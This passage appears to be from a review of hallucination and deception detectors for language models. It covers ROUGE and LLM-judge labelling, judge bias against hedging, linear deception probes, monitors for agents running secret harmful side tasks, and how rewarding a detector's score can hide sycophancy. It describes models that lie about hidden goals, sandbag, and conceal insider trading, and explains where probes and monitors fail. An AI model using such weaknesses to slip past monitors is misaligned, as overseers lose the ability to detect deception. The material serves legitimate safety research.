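SAPLMA (2023) is a linear probe on one layer's activations at the last token. DRIFT averages the activations over the whole reply at each of four layers and gives a linear classifier the differences between layers. The two averaged 0.88 on HaluBench across the 12 models. The differences between layers don't seem to matter much, because a version of DRIFT that used the layers' activations directly did just as well. SelfCheckGPT, which samples ten more answers and looks for contradictions, did little better than chance.

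These results suggest that supervised probes can detect something useful, but HaluBench may still contain giveaways. TXTEMB scores 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on two of the datasets with leaked answers, although a diagram in the paper shows about 0.50. The answer-expectation probe scores 0.97 on HaluBench, even though the paper describes it as requiring the answer in the prompt. In a separate transfer test, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.725 on HaluBench but only 0.640 on HaluEval. These scores would make sense if many of HaluBench's answers resembled HaluEval's prewritten ones.

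Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table has two exceptions, a probe called PRISM at 0.39 and activation variance at 0.78. PRISM's score could easily be chance, because they held out only a fifth of 500 answers for testing, and a detector that guessed would usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62 on that many. The 0.78 is well outside that range, and they don't discuss it.

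The low scores may also have a simpler explanation. RAGTruth's human labels are older than Llama-3.3-70B, so other models must have written the answers. The probes read Llama's activations as it processed another model's text, and those activations need not contain any trace of that model's uncertainty. A fairer test would use answers written by Llama, with new human labels.

The detectors' original papers don't settle the matter either, since *OpenHalDet* (2026) notes that they used different models, datasets and prompts.

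### Labels based on word overlap

When a model writes its own answers, someone has to decide which ones are wrong. Many studies use ROUGE-L, a measure from research on summarisation. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer has *n* and the reference has *m*, then

ROUGE-L F₁ = 2L / (n + m).

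Answers that score below a threshold, often 0.3, count as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of answers this rule misclassifies. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so the answer scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. Another model's answer, "23 episodes", scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

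When the reference answer is one word, the rule rejects every answer of six or more words, even correct ones. On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the rule marked 7.8% of Mistral 7B's answers as correct, while GPT-4o-mini marked 39.0% as correct when judging the same answers against the same references.

Three people then labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. The table compares the two methods with their consensus.

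| | ROUGE-L | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Agreement with people | 0.142 | 0.723 |

These figures fit a sample with 70 hallucinations and 130 correct answers, if "agreement" means Cohen's κ. Both methods then caught 67 of the hallucinations, but ROUGE also flagged 100 correct answers and the judge flagged 24. (One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, which is the opposite of what the table shows.)

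The researchers deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE would do better on a random sample. Over all the answers, ROUGE's precision against the judge's labels was 0.629 for Mistral and 0.728 for a Llama model, so about 37% and 27% of the answers it labelled as hallucinations were correct according to the judge.

### What relabelling did to the detectors

Switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered many detectors' scores. The largest reported drop was for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own answer. Its AUROC on Mistral's NQ-Open answers fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The reported figure of 45.9% is relative to the new score, and the drop is 31% relative to the old one. Chance is 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

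Answer length did even better than perplexity under ROUGE. Its AUROC on the same answers was 0.934, higher than that of any detector, but it dropped to 0.634 under the judge's labels. Much of the performance measured with ROUGE therefore came from recognising long answers. Repeating the content of Mistral's answers, which leaves the facts unchanged, also raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

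Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove a general version of this. Random labelling errors can pull AUROC towards 0.5, as with the labels for lies, but they don't favour any method. Errors that correlate with a detector's scores can systematically raise or lower its AUROC and change which detector ranks first.

Answer length creates this kind of correlation because some detectors use formulas that depend on it. One common method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer scores 0.59 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12, so the longer answer looks much less certain. Labels based on ROUGE also penalise long answers, so the detector and the label agree for a reason unrelated to truth.

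The two studies differ on how well answer length detects hallucinations once a judge supplies the labels. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, the length baselines came last. In *The Illusion of Progress*, they rivalled complex methods when the prompt included five example answers. For Mistral, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers differ. For Llama, the variation in length reached 0.751, compared with 0.784 for the best detector.

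Part of the difference may be that Santilli and colleagues used the length of a single answer, which also did worse than the sampled versions for Llama. Refusals may also matter, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations even though a refusal contains no false claim. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in this setting, and these refusals make up more than a quarter of its answers labelled as hallucinations. Refusals have stock wording and are longer than an answer like "Paris", so a detector could find them without detecting any errors. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 117 questions and length still worked as a detector on its answers.

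### Judges and hedged answers

Judges agree with people much better than ROUGE does, but they also respond to wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" change a judge's verdict. It starts from 2,000 answers that people had marked correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added common expressions of certainty or uncertainty without changing the content, and human annotators checked the results. Five judges then graded each answer against a reference.

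The table shows how often the judges were right about answers written by GPT-4.

| Judge | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
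| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |

Every judge except GPT-4-turbo was more likely to mark an answer as wrong if it was hedged. This made them look more accurate on wrong answers, so a test that used only hallucinations would not have revealed the problem. Expressions of certainty had a much smaller effect.

Human graders didn't react this way. They judged 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones correctly. With only 100 answers in each group, the study could have missed a small effect, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's.

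The judges' error is a particular problem for hallucination detection, because a hedge is not a reason to flag an answer, whether the claim is true or false. Hedging makes a false claim less of a hallucination, and it doesn't affect whether a true claim is true.

A detector trained on labels from a judge like this can learn the same bias. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers and hedges 200 of them. A judge with GPT-4o's error rates would label about 53 of the hedged answers and 58 of the 800 plain ones wrong. Hedged answers would make up a fifth of the correct answers but nearly half of the false alarms. If a detector learned this bias, a developer who used its score as a reward would discourage honest uncertainty.

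It is unclear whether newer judges still penalise hedging, since the five in the study date from 2023 and 2024 and later work has mostly tested other biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reason before giving a verdict are more robust to every bias it tested, such as a preference for longer answers or majority opinions, but it did not test for a bias against hedging.

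Newer judges still respond to form. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, people chose the formatted version 57% of the time and those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was nearly neutral about formatting, although hedges had affected it strongly. A judge that resists one surface feature may therefore be sensitive to another, so developers would need to test for hedging directly.

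### Is length a shortcut or a real sign of error?

Longer answers are likely to contain more errors because they make more claims. If each claim is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *k* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* were 5%, for example, this probability would be 5% for one claim and 64% for 20. *The Illusion of Progress* adds that an early mistake can lead a model into further ones as it elaborates.

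Length therefore does correlate with error, but it doesn't show which claim is false. It can also be a proxy for something else, such as the type of question. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays, asking each model to describe the image, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and suggest possible diagnoses. Length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 across all outputs, and up to 0.908 for a single model.

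The labels came mainly from a program that looked for the names of findings and compared them with the radiologist's report. The program agreed well with human annotations (κ = 0.870). The judge was much worse at recognizing clean outputs. It flagged 34 of the 38 outputs that people considered clean. Its F₁ was 0.907, but flagging every output would have scored 0.901.

Length worked much less well within each kind of question, with an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions.

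| | Yes-or-no question | Description | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 187 | 1,229 | 1,834 |
| Share with hallucinations | 20.8% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

A detector that flagged every answer except those to yes-or-no questions would have an AUROC of about 0.91 on these outputs, slightly better than the 0.898 for length. So for this model, length may have been little more than a proxy for which question Wang and Li had asked.

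Even the 0.789 for diagnoses may come mostly from differences between models. One of the six, BiomedCLIP, matches the image to a fixed list of findings instead of writing prose, so its outputs are very short. It hallucinated in 79.1% of its diagnoses, compared with at least 96.5% for the other five models. Flagging every output that didn't come from BiomedCLIP would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Wang and Li recommend length as a trigger for human review, which could be useful if the mix of questions and models stays the same. Length might hardly help a hospital that used only one model to suggest diagnoses.

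Comparing answers of similar length can show whether a detector depends on length. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, did this for a model that uses external tools, for example to book a flight. A hallucination here is a detail the user never gave, such as an invented travel date. Their detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of added weights that runs alongside the model and names the invented detail. It had an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.915 for a fine-tuned text-based detector of similar size.

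When the model's outputs were divided into four groups by length, the Latent Critic's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, and the text-based detector's was between 0.894 and 0.968. Hallucinations were somewhat more common among the longer outputs, but a detector that relied on length would have lost most of its accuracy within the groups. The Latent Critic also scored higher on the longest tenth of outputs (0.865 against 0.803), but with only 31 examples that difference could be chance.

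Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also tested a simple check of whether each detail appeared in the conversation. Its AUROC was only 0.670, because 51.1% of the invented details did appear there, often in connection with something else. For example, the user's hotel date could turn up as the flight date. Some legitimate details were also only implied. Simple word matching therefore can't explain the Latent Critic's score, although the check doesn't rule out subtler cues in the wording.

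## Does reading a model's internal activations avoid the shortcut?

A language model computes its activations from its input text, so they encode the wording as well as whatever the model has inferred from it. A probe trained on them can therefore learn a lexical shortcut, just as a text-based detector can. The probe may also pick up information missing from the visible text, such as whether the model represents its own answer as true.

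### How to build a probe

Several later studies start from the recipe in Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). It has five steps.

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply to two system prompts. One begins "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other "Pretend you are a deceptive person".
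2. Choose a layer of the network and record its activations at each token of the reply. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gives a vector of 8,192 numbers per token. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the statement breaks off around "The blue whale is the", before it has become true or false.
3. Fit a linear direction. Logistic regression finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *w·h + b* high for vectors recorded under the deceptive prompt and low for vectors recorded under the honest one.
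4. Score a new reply by averaging *w·h + b* over its tokens.
5. Run the probe on ordinary chat and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of those replies exceed.

This training data contains no lies. Both classes contain the same words and stop before the claim is complete, so they differ only in the earlier instruction, which the model's attention mechanism carries forward into the reply. The probe learns to recognise when a model has been instructed to deceive. It could be detecting an intention to deceive or just a trace of the prompt, and we can't tell which from the training data.

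The averaging in step 4 is one of several ways to combine token scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six. The table applies four of them to an invented 100-token reply, in which each token of a five-token lie scores 4 and every other token scores −0.5.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Score for the reply |
|---|---|
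| Mean over all tokens | −0.28 |
| Highest average over any 40 tokens in a row | 0.06 |
| Weighted mean that favours high scores (softmax, temperature 5) | 0.02 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 4.00 |

Averaging a probe's token scores dilutes the signal from a lie with the scores of the honest tokens. Using the maximum score detects the lie, but would also flag an innocent reply that contains a single alarming word.

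A probe of this kind can even work as a word-count classifier. At the input to the first layer of a model like Llama, the activation at each token is just a fixed vector *e* for that token. If *f* is the share of the reply that each token makes up, the mean score is

score = Σ f(token) · (w·e(token)) + b,

which is a weighted sum of word frequencies. Each later layer adds to this vector, so much of the information about the words usually survives into the layers that researchers probe.

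Researchers usually keep probes simple because, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* explains, a very flexible probe may succeed through its own capacity to learn and reveal little about the model. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't work out whether two things differ, such as the model's answer and the answer the model represents as true. If a linear probe detects lies in data without giveaways, the model has probably already made that comparison. But a simple probe can still rely on a shortcut, because a giveaway phrase is even easier to detect with a weighted sum than a lie is.

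### Apollo's results

Apollo Research tested its main probe on more realistic situations, such as Llama-3.3-70B concealing insider trading or underperforming on purpose in safety evaluations. The probe transferred well from its training statements about subjects such as whales, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

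However, the 1% false positive rate applies only to chat unrelated to deception. Apollo Research notes that the probe fires much less on such chat, and that it may therefore partly detect text *related* to deception. The rate on honest replies about fraud could be much higher. The probe also fired on confessions, in which the model honestly admits to an earlier deception and so uses the vocabulary of lying.

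A good AUROC on one comparison doesn't guarantee that a probe will work on another. Apollo trained a second probe on role-plays in which the model's character has an incentive to lie. It separated deceptive replies well from honest ones, but not from ordinary chat. A third probe used activations taken after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. It separated deceptive replies from ordinary chat almost perfectly.

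GPT-4o, judging from the transcript alone, did about as well as Apollo's best probes, even though Apollo had put more effort into improving the probes. The deception in these tests must therefore have been mostly recognisable from the text. The results show that a probe can match a judge that needs much more compute, but they aren't evidence that the probe used information that wasn't in the transcript.

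### Honest replies that resemble lies

*Position* stress-tested Apollo's two main probes by measuring how often they flag honest replies that resemble deceptive ones, such as sarcasm, a persona's mistaken beliefs or a line that someone else wrote. Every flag counts as a false positive.

| Task | Probe trained on paired instructions | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactual statements, reciting a line | 87% to 100% | 87% to 100% |
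| Medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Alien visitor, paraphrasing, translating | Below 36% | Below 36% |

The most informative comparison is between reciting and paraphrasing, because in both the model reproduces a character's lie at the user's request. They differ mainly in the system prompt, which makes the model an actor in a scene for reciting and a writing assistant for paraphrasing. The probes flagged recitations nearly every time and paraphrases far less often, so they seem to respond more to the model speaking in character than to the deceptive content.

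Averaging could explain part of this difference. Nearly half of the words in the paraphrase printed in the paper are neutral commentary, such as an explanation that the new version keeps the original meaning. Those words would lower the mean score even if the probe scored the lie itself highly.

The low rate for the alien may also be due to its answers being true. In the printed examples, the alien correctly says that the largest country on Earth is Russia, whereas the peasant believes that the human eye can see evil spirits. If many of the alien's other answers are true as well, the probe may have passed them without detecting that the persona was harmless.

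These tests use one model and two probes, and false positive rates don't show whether the probes would still rank real lies above recited lies. But the rates are high enough to matter even if such replies are rare. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's honest replies are sarcasm, games or lines in a script, and a probe flags 90% of them and 1% of the other honest replies. Its overall false positive rate would be 2.8%, and about two thirds of the false alarms would come from that 2% of replies.

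### Different prompts, different probes

If a probe learns what separates two prompts, the choice of prompts should strongly affect its performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested this with 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

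The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of particular statements. The variance figures alone don't establish that, because a new pair of prompts changes both the intention and the wording. A probe that had learned only the wording would also depend heavily on its prompts.

The comparison of different probes is better evidence. Probes trained with prompts about evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies scored the same replies very similarly, with correlations of 0.84 or more. Probes trained on seven pairs of non-deceptive prompts, about jokes or ignorance for example, formed a separate group. The deception probes therefore share something beyond the words of any one prompt.

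The Gemma probe doesn't detect every kind of deception. With Apollo's original prompts, its average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to convince someone of a falsehood, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on questions where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. When the researchers used separate validation data to choose one pair of prompts in advance, the average rose only to 0.721.

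Choosing the best prompts for each dataset after seeing the results gave a score of 0.797. Because this method partly rewards luck, the researchers also chose the best prompts on half of each dataset and tested them on the other half. Those prompts ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so much of the advantage was real. A developer would still have to know which kind of deception to expect.

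The original probe may be detecting situations that call for lying, whether or not the model lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the original probe still flags the answer, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies doesn't. The original probe also flagged many pieces of ordinary fiction.

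### Scores below chance

Liars' Bench, a benchmark from 2025, collects lies that differ in their subject and in the model's reason for telling them. Detectors that do well on some of its lies often fail on others. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried to find out why in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe at an early layer (a fifth of the way through the network) and a later one (two thirds). The last column is for a probe trained on half of the test set itself, using later-layer activations taken after a follow-up question.

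| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for instance whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about biological or cyber weapons | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probe had an AUROC of 0.13, which means it usually scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The original benchmark paper reported 0.12 for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B in the same test, so the result wasn't due to a mistake in the set-up. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge as the opposite of a direct fabrication.

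A more ordinary explanation is that the probe responds to suspicious-sounding text. The lie in this test is a denial such as "I don't know how to do that", which looks like a cautious refusal, while the honest reply admits to dangerous knowledge. Such a probe would score the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie. One could test this with tasks the model really knows nothing about. If its truthful denials scored as low as the false ones, the probe would be responding to the form of the reply.

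More complicated probes didn't solve the problem. Neither did training on all three kinds of lies together, which wasn't the best option on any test set. The high scores in the last column show that the activations contain something that separates the two classes in each test, but it may be a shortcut specific to that test. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned lie detectors, which read text, had a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar lies, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

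Changing only the style of the text can break a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style changed. Probes trained on varied styles reached an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983, even on styles absent from their training data. The activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the first probes had learned to depend on the style of a narrow dataset.

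### Statements that mislead without being false

Other researchers avoid prompts about deception and train *truth probes*, which learn to distinguish true from false statements. They hope the probes will classify a model's lies as false. But deception doesn't require a false statement. In a US bankruptcy hearing, a man named Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He answered truthfully that his company had once had one, which hid the fact that he'd had one too.

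For *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what industry Broadcom operates in is that it originally manufactured LEDs. When given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama 3.1 8B for 67.

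Berger trained one set of truth probes on single statements and another on short dialogues, in which a question comes before each statement. The table shows how many of the prewritten answers each probe flagged.

| Model and training data | Lies | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
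| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on single statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Berger concludes that training on dialogues helps, and suggests that those probes may have picked up deceptiveness as well as falsity.

Berger tested those probes on the answers without the questions. The probes flagged answers like "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" two to three times as often as honest ones, even though that statement can't mislead anyone about Broadcom's current industry if nobody has asked about it. They must have been responding to something other than truth or deceptiveness, perhaps to how unusual the statement is.

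The dialogue probes could rely on a different shortcut, because misleading answers often fail to address the question. In one example, the question is about a hippopotamus's diet, and the misleading answer describes what most African predators hunt. Testing the probes on irrelevant but harmless answers would show whether they detect an attempt to mislead or only a poor fit between question and answer.

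### Probes that use more than wording

Some results don't fit the view that probes do no more than count words, although the results above and Wang and colleagues' probes for harmful requests could suggest it. *Structured but Silent* tested whether probes on four models could identify which capabilities a query calls for. The probes got all three required labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of ordinary queries, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for text baselines that used word frequencies, short strings of characters or a general-purpose text embedding. On queries with misleading wording, the probes dropped to between 58.2% and 62.3%, and the baselines to between 35.9% and 38.6%.

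The probes' lead over the best baseline therefore grew from about 7–9 points to about 20–24 points when the wording was misleading. Ordinary test data understates this difference because a baseline that already scores well leaves a probe little room to beat it. Misleading wording also greatly lowered the probes' scores, so they were using some of the same cues as the baselines.

McKenzie and colleagues compared how well probes and stronger text-based detectors identify high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a bad reply could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and its early examples relied on a few telltale words. The researchers changed how they generated the data and used a word-count classifier to remove examples dominated by words such as "minor" or "trivial".

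Probes on Llama-3.3-70B, trained on the cleaned data, had an average AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets from other sources. They performed about as well as prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute if the activations were already available. The largest prompted models did better. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text-based detector caught 55%.

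Filtering the training data by word counts evidently left some shortcuts in place, because the probe still responded to individual words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical language could also cause it to miss high-stakes prompts, such as one that promoted "responsible" money laundering.

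### Identical denials

*Telling FIBS* provides the best evidence that a probe can detect a lie without relying on the wording. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to represent as false. In most cases, the transcript itself contains the evidence that the statement is false, for instance when the model misreports a fact stated earlier.

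Many of the transcripts end with a question about the model's previous reply, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes-or-no answer. That answer is false if it is "no" after an honest reply or "yes" after a lie. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first reply nor the final answer predicts the label on its own. The probe must use the relation between them, which is much closer to what makes something a lie.

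At test time, the researchers often add such a question, fill in both answers and subtract one probe score from the other. If an alarming word earlier in the conversation raises both scores by the same amount, it has no effect on the difference.

They then tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each further trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. In the cleanest comparison, two versions deny having the same goal but only one has it, so the same denial is a lie from one and true from the other. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning, so nothing in the transcripts distinguished the two. A text-based detector could do no better than chance, but the probe had an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

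A second test makes it unlikely that the probe is just telling the two models in this comparison apart rather than detecting lies. The researchers asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, then compared its false denials with its true ones. AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two trained to keep the user's gender secret, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths.

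Two details make the result less impressive. First, the researchers kept only lies that the model's written reasoning had given away, and removed the reasoning before they applied the probe. Lies that the model never spells out may be harder to detect. Second, a simple baseline did just as well. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "no" and "yes". This self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the probe had 0.908. So although a reader of the transcript can't see the information, reading activations isn't the only way to get it.

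The self-report baseline also nearly matched the probes on another test. The researchers found questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then gave it a hint that led it to change its answer. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best kind of probe and the self-report both identified the changed answers almost perfectly.

One of the eight versions shows that the right label can be unclear even when researchers have created the lie themselves. It recommends a fictional company to business customers, but behaves like the original model with users on the free plan. The probe detected its false denials of this goal to business customers with an AUROC of 0.997, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not represent itself as having the goal. If so, the probe is right not to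 flag a lie, but a developer who audited the model through the free plan would not discover the goal.

### Hidden side tasks

*Telling FIBS* also reports the most practical comparison with text-based detectors. The researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. They then used probes to identify the steps that served the side task. The best had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of environments and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text-based monitors that read the agent's actions.

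These differences are small, but the gap is wider when false alarms have to be rare. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3, a large language model used as a judge.

The judge was at a disadvantage because it couldn't see the agent's reasoning or system prompt. The probe's activations come from a model that was given the secret instructions, so the probe could have detected the instructions rather than the sabotage. The researchers' labels partly guard against this, since steps from before the sabotage began count as innocent even in runs with a side task. If a share *q* of the innocent steps comes from such runs, a detector that recognised only the instructions would have an AUROC of 1 − *q*/2, or 0.90 if *q* is 20%. To score higher, a probe would also have to distinguish sabotage from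 innocent steps within a run.

### Which comparisons are fair?

The comparison is realistic for a developer who can't show the system prompt to an outside monitor. But it doesn't show that activations are better evidence than text, because the two detectors had access to different parts of the conversation. Giving the judge everything the agent had read would test whether they are.

Training data can make a comparison just as unequal. In *Structured but Silent*, the probes learned from 1,600 labelled queries, while the models themselves saw only four examples before classifying the queries. The models did far worse than the probes and also worse than the word-count baseline, which suggests that the number of examples explains a good part of the gap. McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of probes with fine-tuned models is fairer, because both kinds of detector learned from the same conversations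 and were tested on the same new datasets.

A probe that beats a word-count baseline may still rely on subtler features of the wording. A harder test is to compare it with a strong text-based detector that has the same text and labelled examples. The identical denials show that a probe's score can depend on something other than wording, but they aren't a fair comparison between the two methods because a text-based detector can't tell them apart.

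A probe has an advantage over a text-based detector when the answer depends on what the particular model represents as true, or on instructions and reasoning that the detector isn't given. The clearest case is a model lying about its own goals. In principle, a text-based detector with complete information about a model could reproduce any probe's output, but real detectors have much less information.

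A text-based detector has an advantage over a probe when the monitored model is confidently wrong. If the model states a false date with confidence, a lie-detection probe should classify the statement as honest, and a hallucination probe may detect no uncertainty. A text-based judge that can recall or look up the correct date would catch the error. A judge can also assess replies from models whose activations are unavailable, or from models other than the one a probe was trained on.

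The two kinds of detector also make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues took the conversations with the least certain probe scores, ran a text-based detector on them, and averaged the two scores. The combination beat either detector alone in every case except with the largest prompted model, and it sometimes helped even when the text-based detector was weaker than the probe.

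## Why does a shortcut matter more once the detector's score is a reward?

A detector that only monitors a model doesn't affect the model's replies. If developers use the detector's score as a reward, training makes high-scoring replies more common, which changes the text the detector judges. A phrase that appeared in most sycophantic replies before training may appear in few of them afterwards.

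### How a reward changes the mix of replies

Developers usually want a higher reward without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. A common objective is

average reward − β·KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the starting model's, and it is zero if they are identical. The number β sets the price of moving away, so a small β allows large changes. For each prompt, the probabilities that maximise this objective are

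new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. Let *p\** be the distribution in the formula and *Z* the starting model's average of exp(reward/β), which must be finite. For any distribution *q*, the objective equals β·log *Z* − β·KL(*q* ‖ *p\**). Only the KL term depends on *q*, and it is zero exactly when *q* = *p\**.

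If one reply earns 1 more point of reward than another and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(2), or about 7.4. If two replies earn the same reward, their relative odds stay the same. So if a detector gives the same score to a dry sycophantic reply and an honest one, its reward doesn't shift the model from the sycophantic reply toward the honest one.

### Penalising a phrase

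In an invented example, every user has made a mistake. A sycophantic reply accepts the mistake and an honest one corrects it. Both kinds of reply can contain "absolutely right", since an honest reply might begin "You're absolutely right to ask, but". The detector flags every reply that contains the phrase, and the developer subtracts 1 from each flagged reply's reward, with β = 0.5.

The middle column of results shows the effect of this penalty. The last column adds another reward, perhaps from users' ratings, that pays 1 for agreeing with the user. (Recall is another name for the true positive rate.)

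| | Before training | Penalty on the phrase | Penalty and reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, with the phrase | 24% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Sycophantic, without it | 6% | 8.9% | 35.1% |
| Honest, with the phrase | 14% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Honest, without it | 56% | 83.4% | 44.4% |
| All sycophantic replies | 30% | 14% | 54% |
| All replies with the phrase | 38% | 8% | 21% |
| Detector's recall | 80% | 35% | 35% |

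The penalty alone cuts sycophancy from 30% to 14%, while the same penalty on sycophancy itself would have cut it to about 5%. The detector now misses most of the remaining sycophancy, and its AUROC has dropped from 0.80 to 0.66. A harsher penalty wouldn't help much, because the odds of sycophancy in replies without the phrase stay at 6 to 56, which keeps the overall rate from falling below 9.7%.

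With the reward for agreeing, sycophancy rises to 54% while use of the phrase falls from 38% to 21%. A developer who watched only the flags would see them nearly halve and might conclude that the training had worked. Sycophancy would have reached 76% without the penalty, so the penalty didn't cause the rise. But it makes the flags a misleading measure of progress, and stronger optimisation makes them more misleading. With β = 0.25, sycophancy would reach 86% and use of the phrase would drop to 6%.

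These percentages assume that training reaches the exact optimum, that every prompt has the same starting shares, and that no other rewards matter. The starting model must also write some sycophantic replies without the phrase, because the formula can only multiply the starting model's probabilities. Real training may miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network can't represent the ideal distribution and β is small, training tends to collapse onto a few outputs. This prediction is qualitative, but it suggests that the formula may understate how much training narrows the range of a model's replies.

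### A good correlation can fail under pressure

Training can lead to a bad reply even when the reward closely tracks quality in the starting model's replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies, in which the reward is 60% quality and 40% a score for something irrelevant.

| Starting share | Quality | Irrelevant score | Reward |
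|---|---|---|---|
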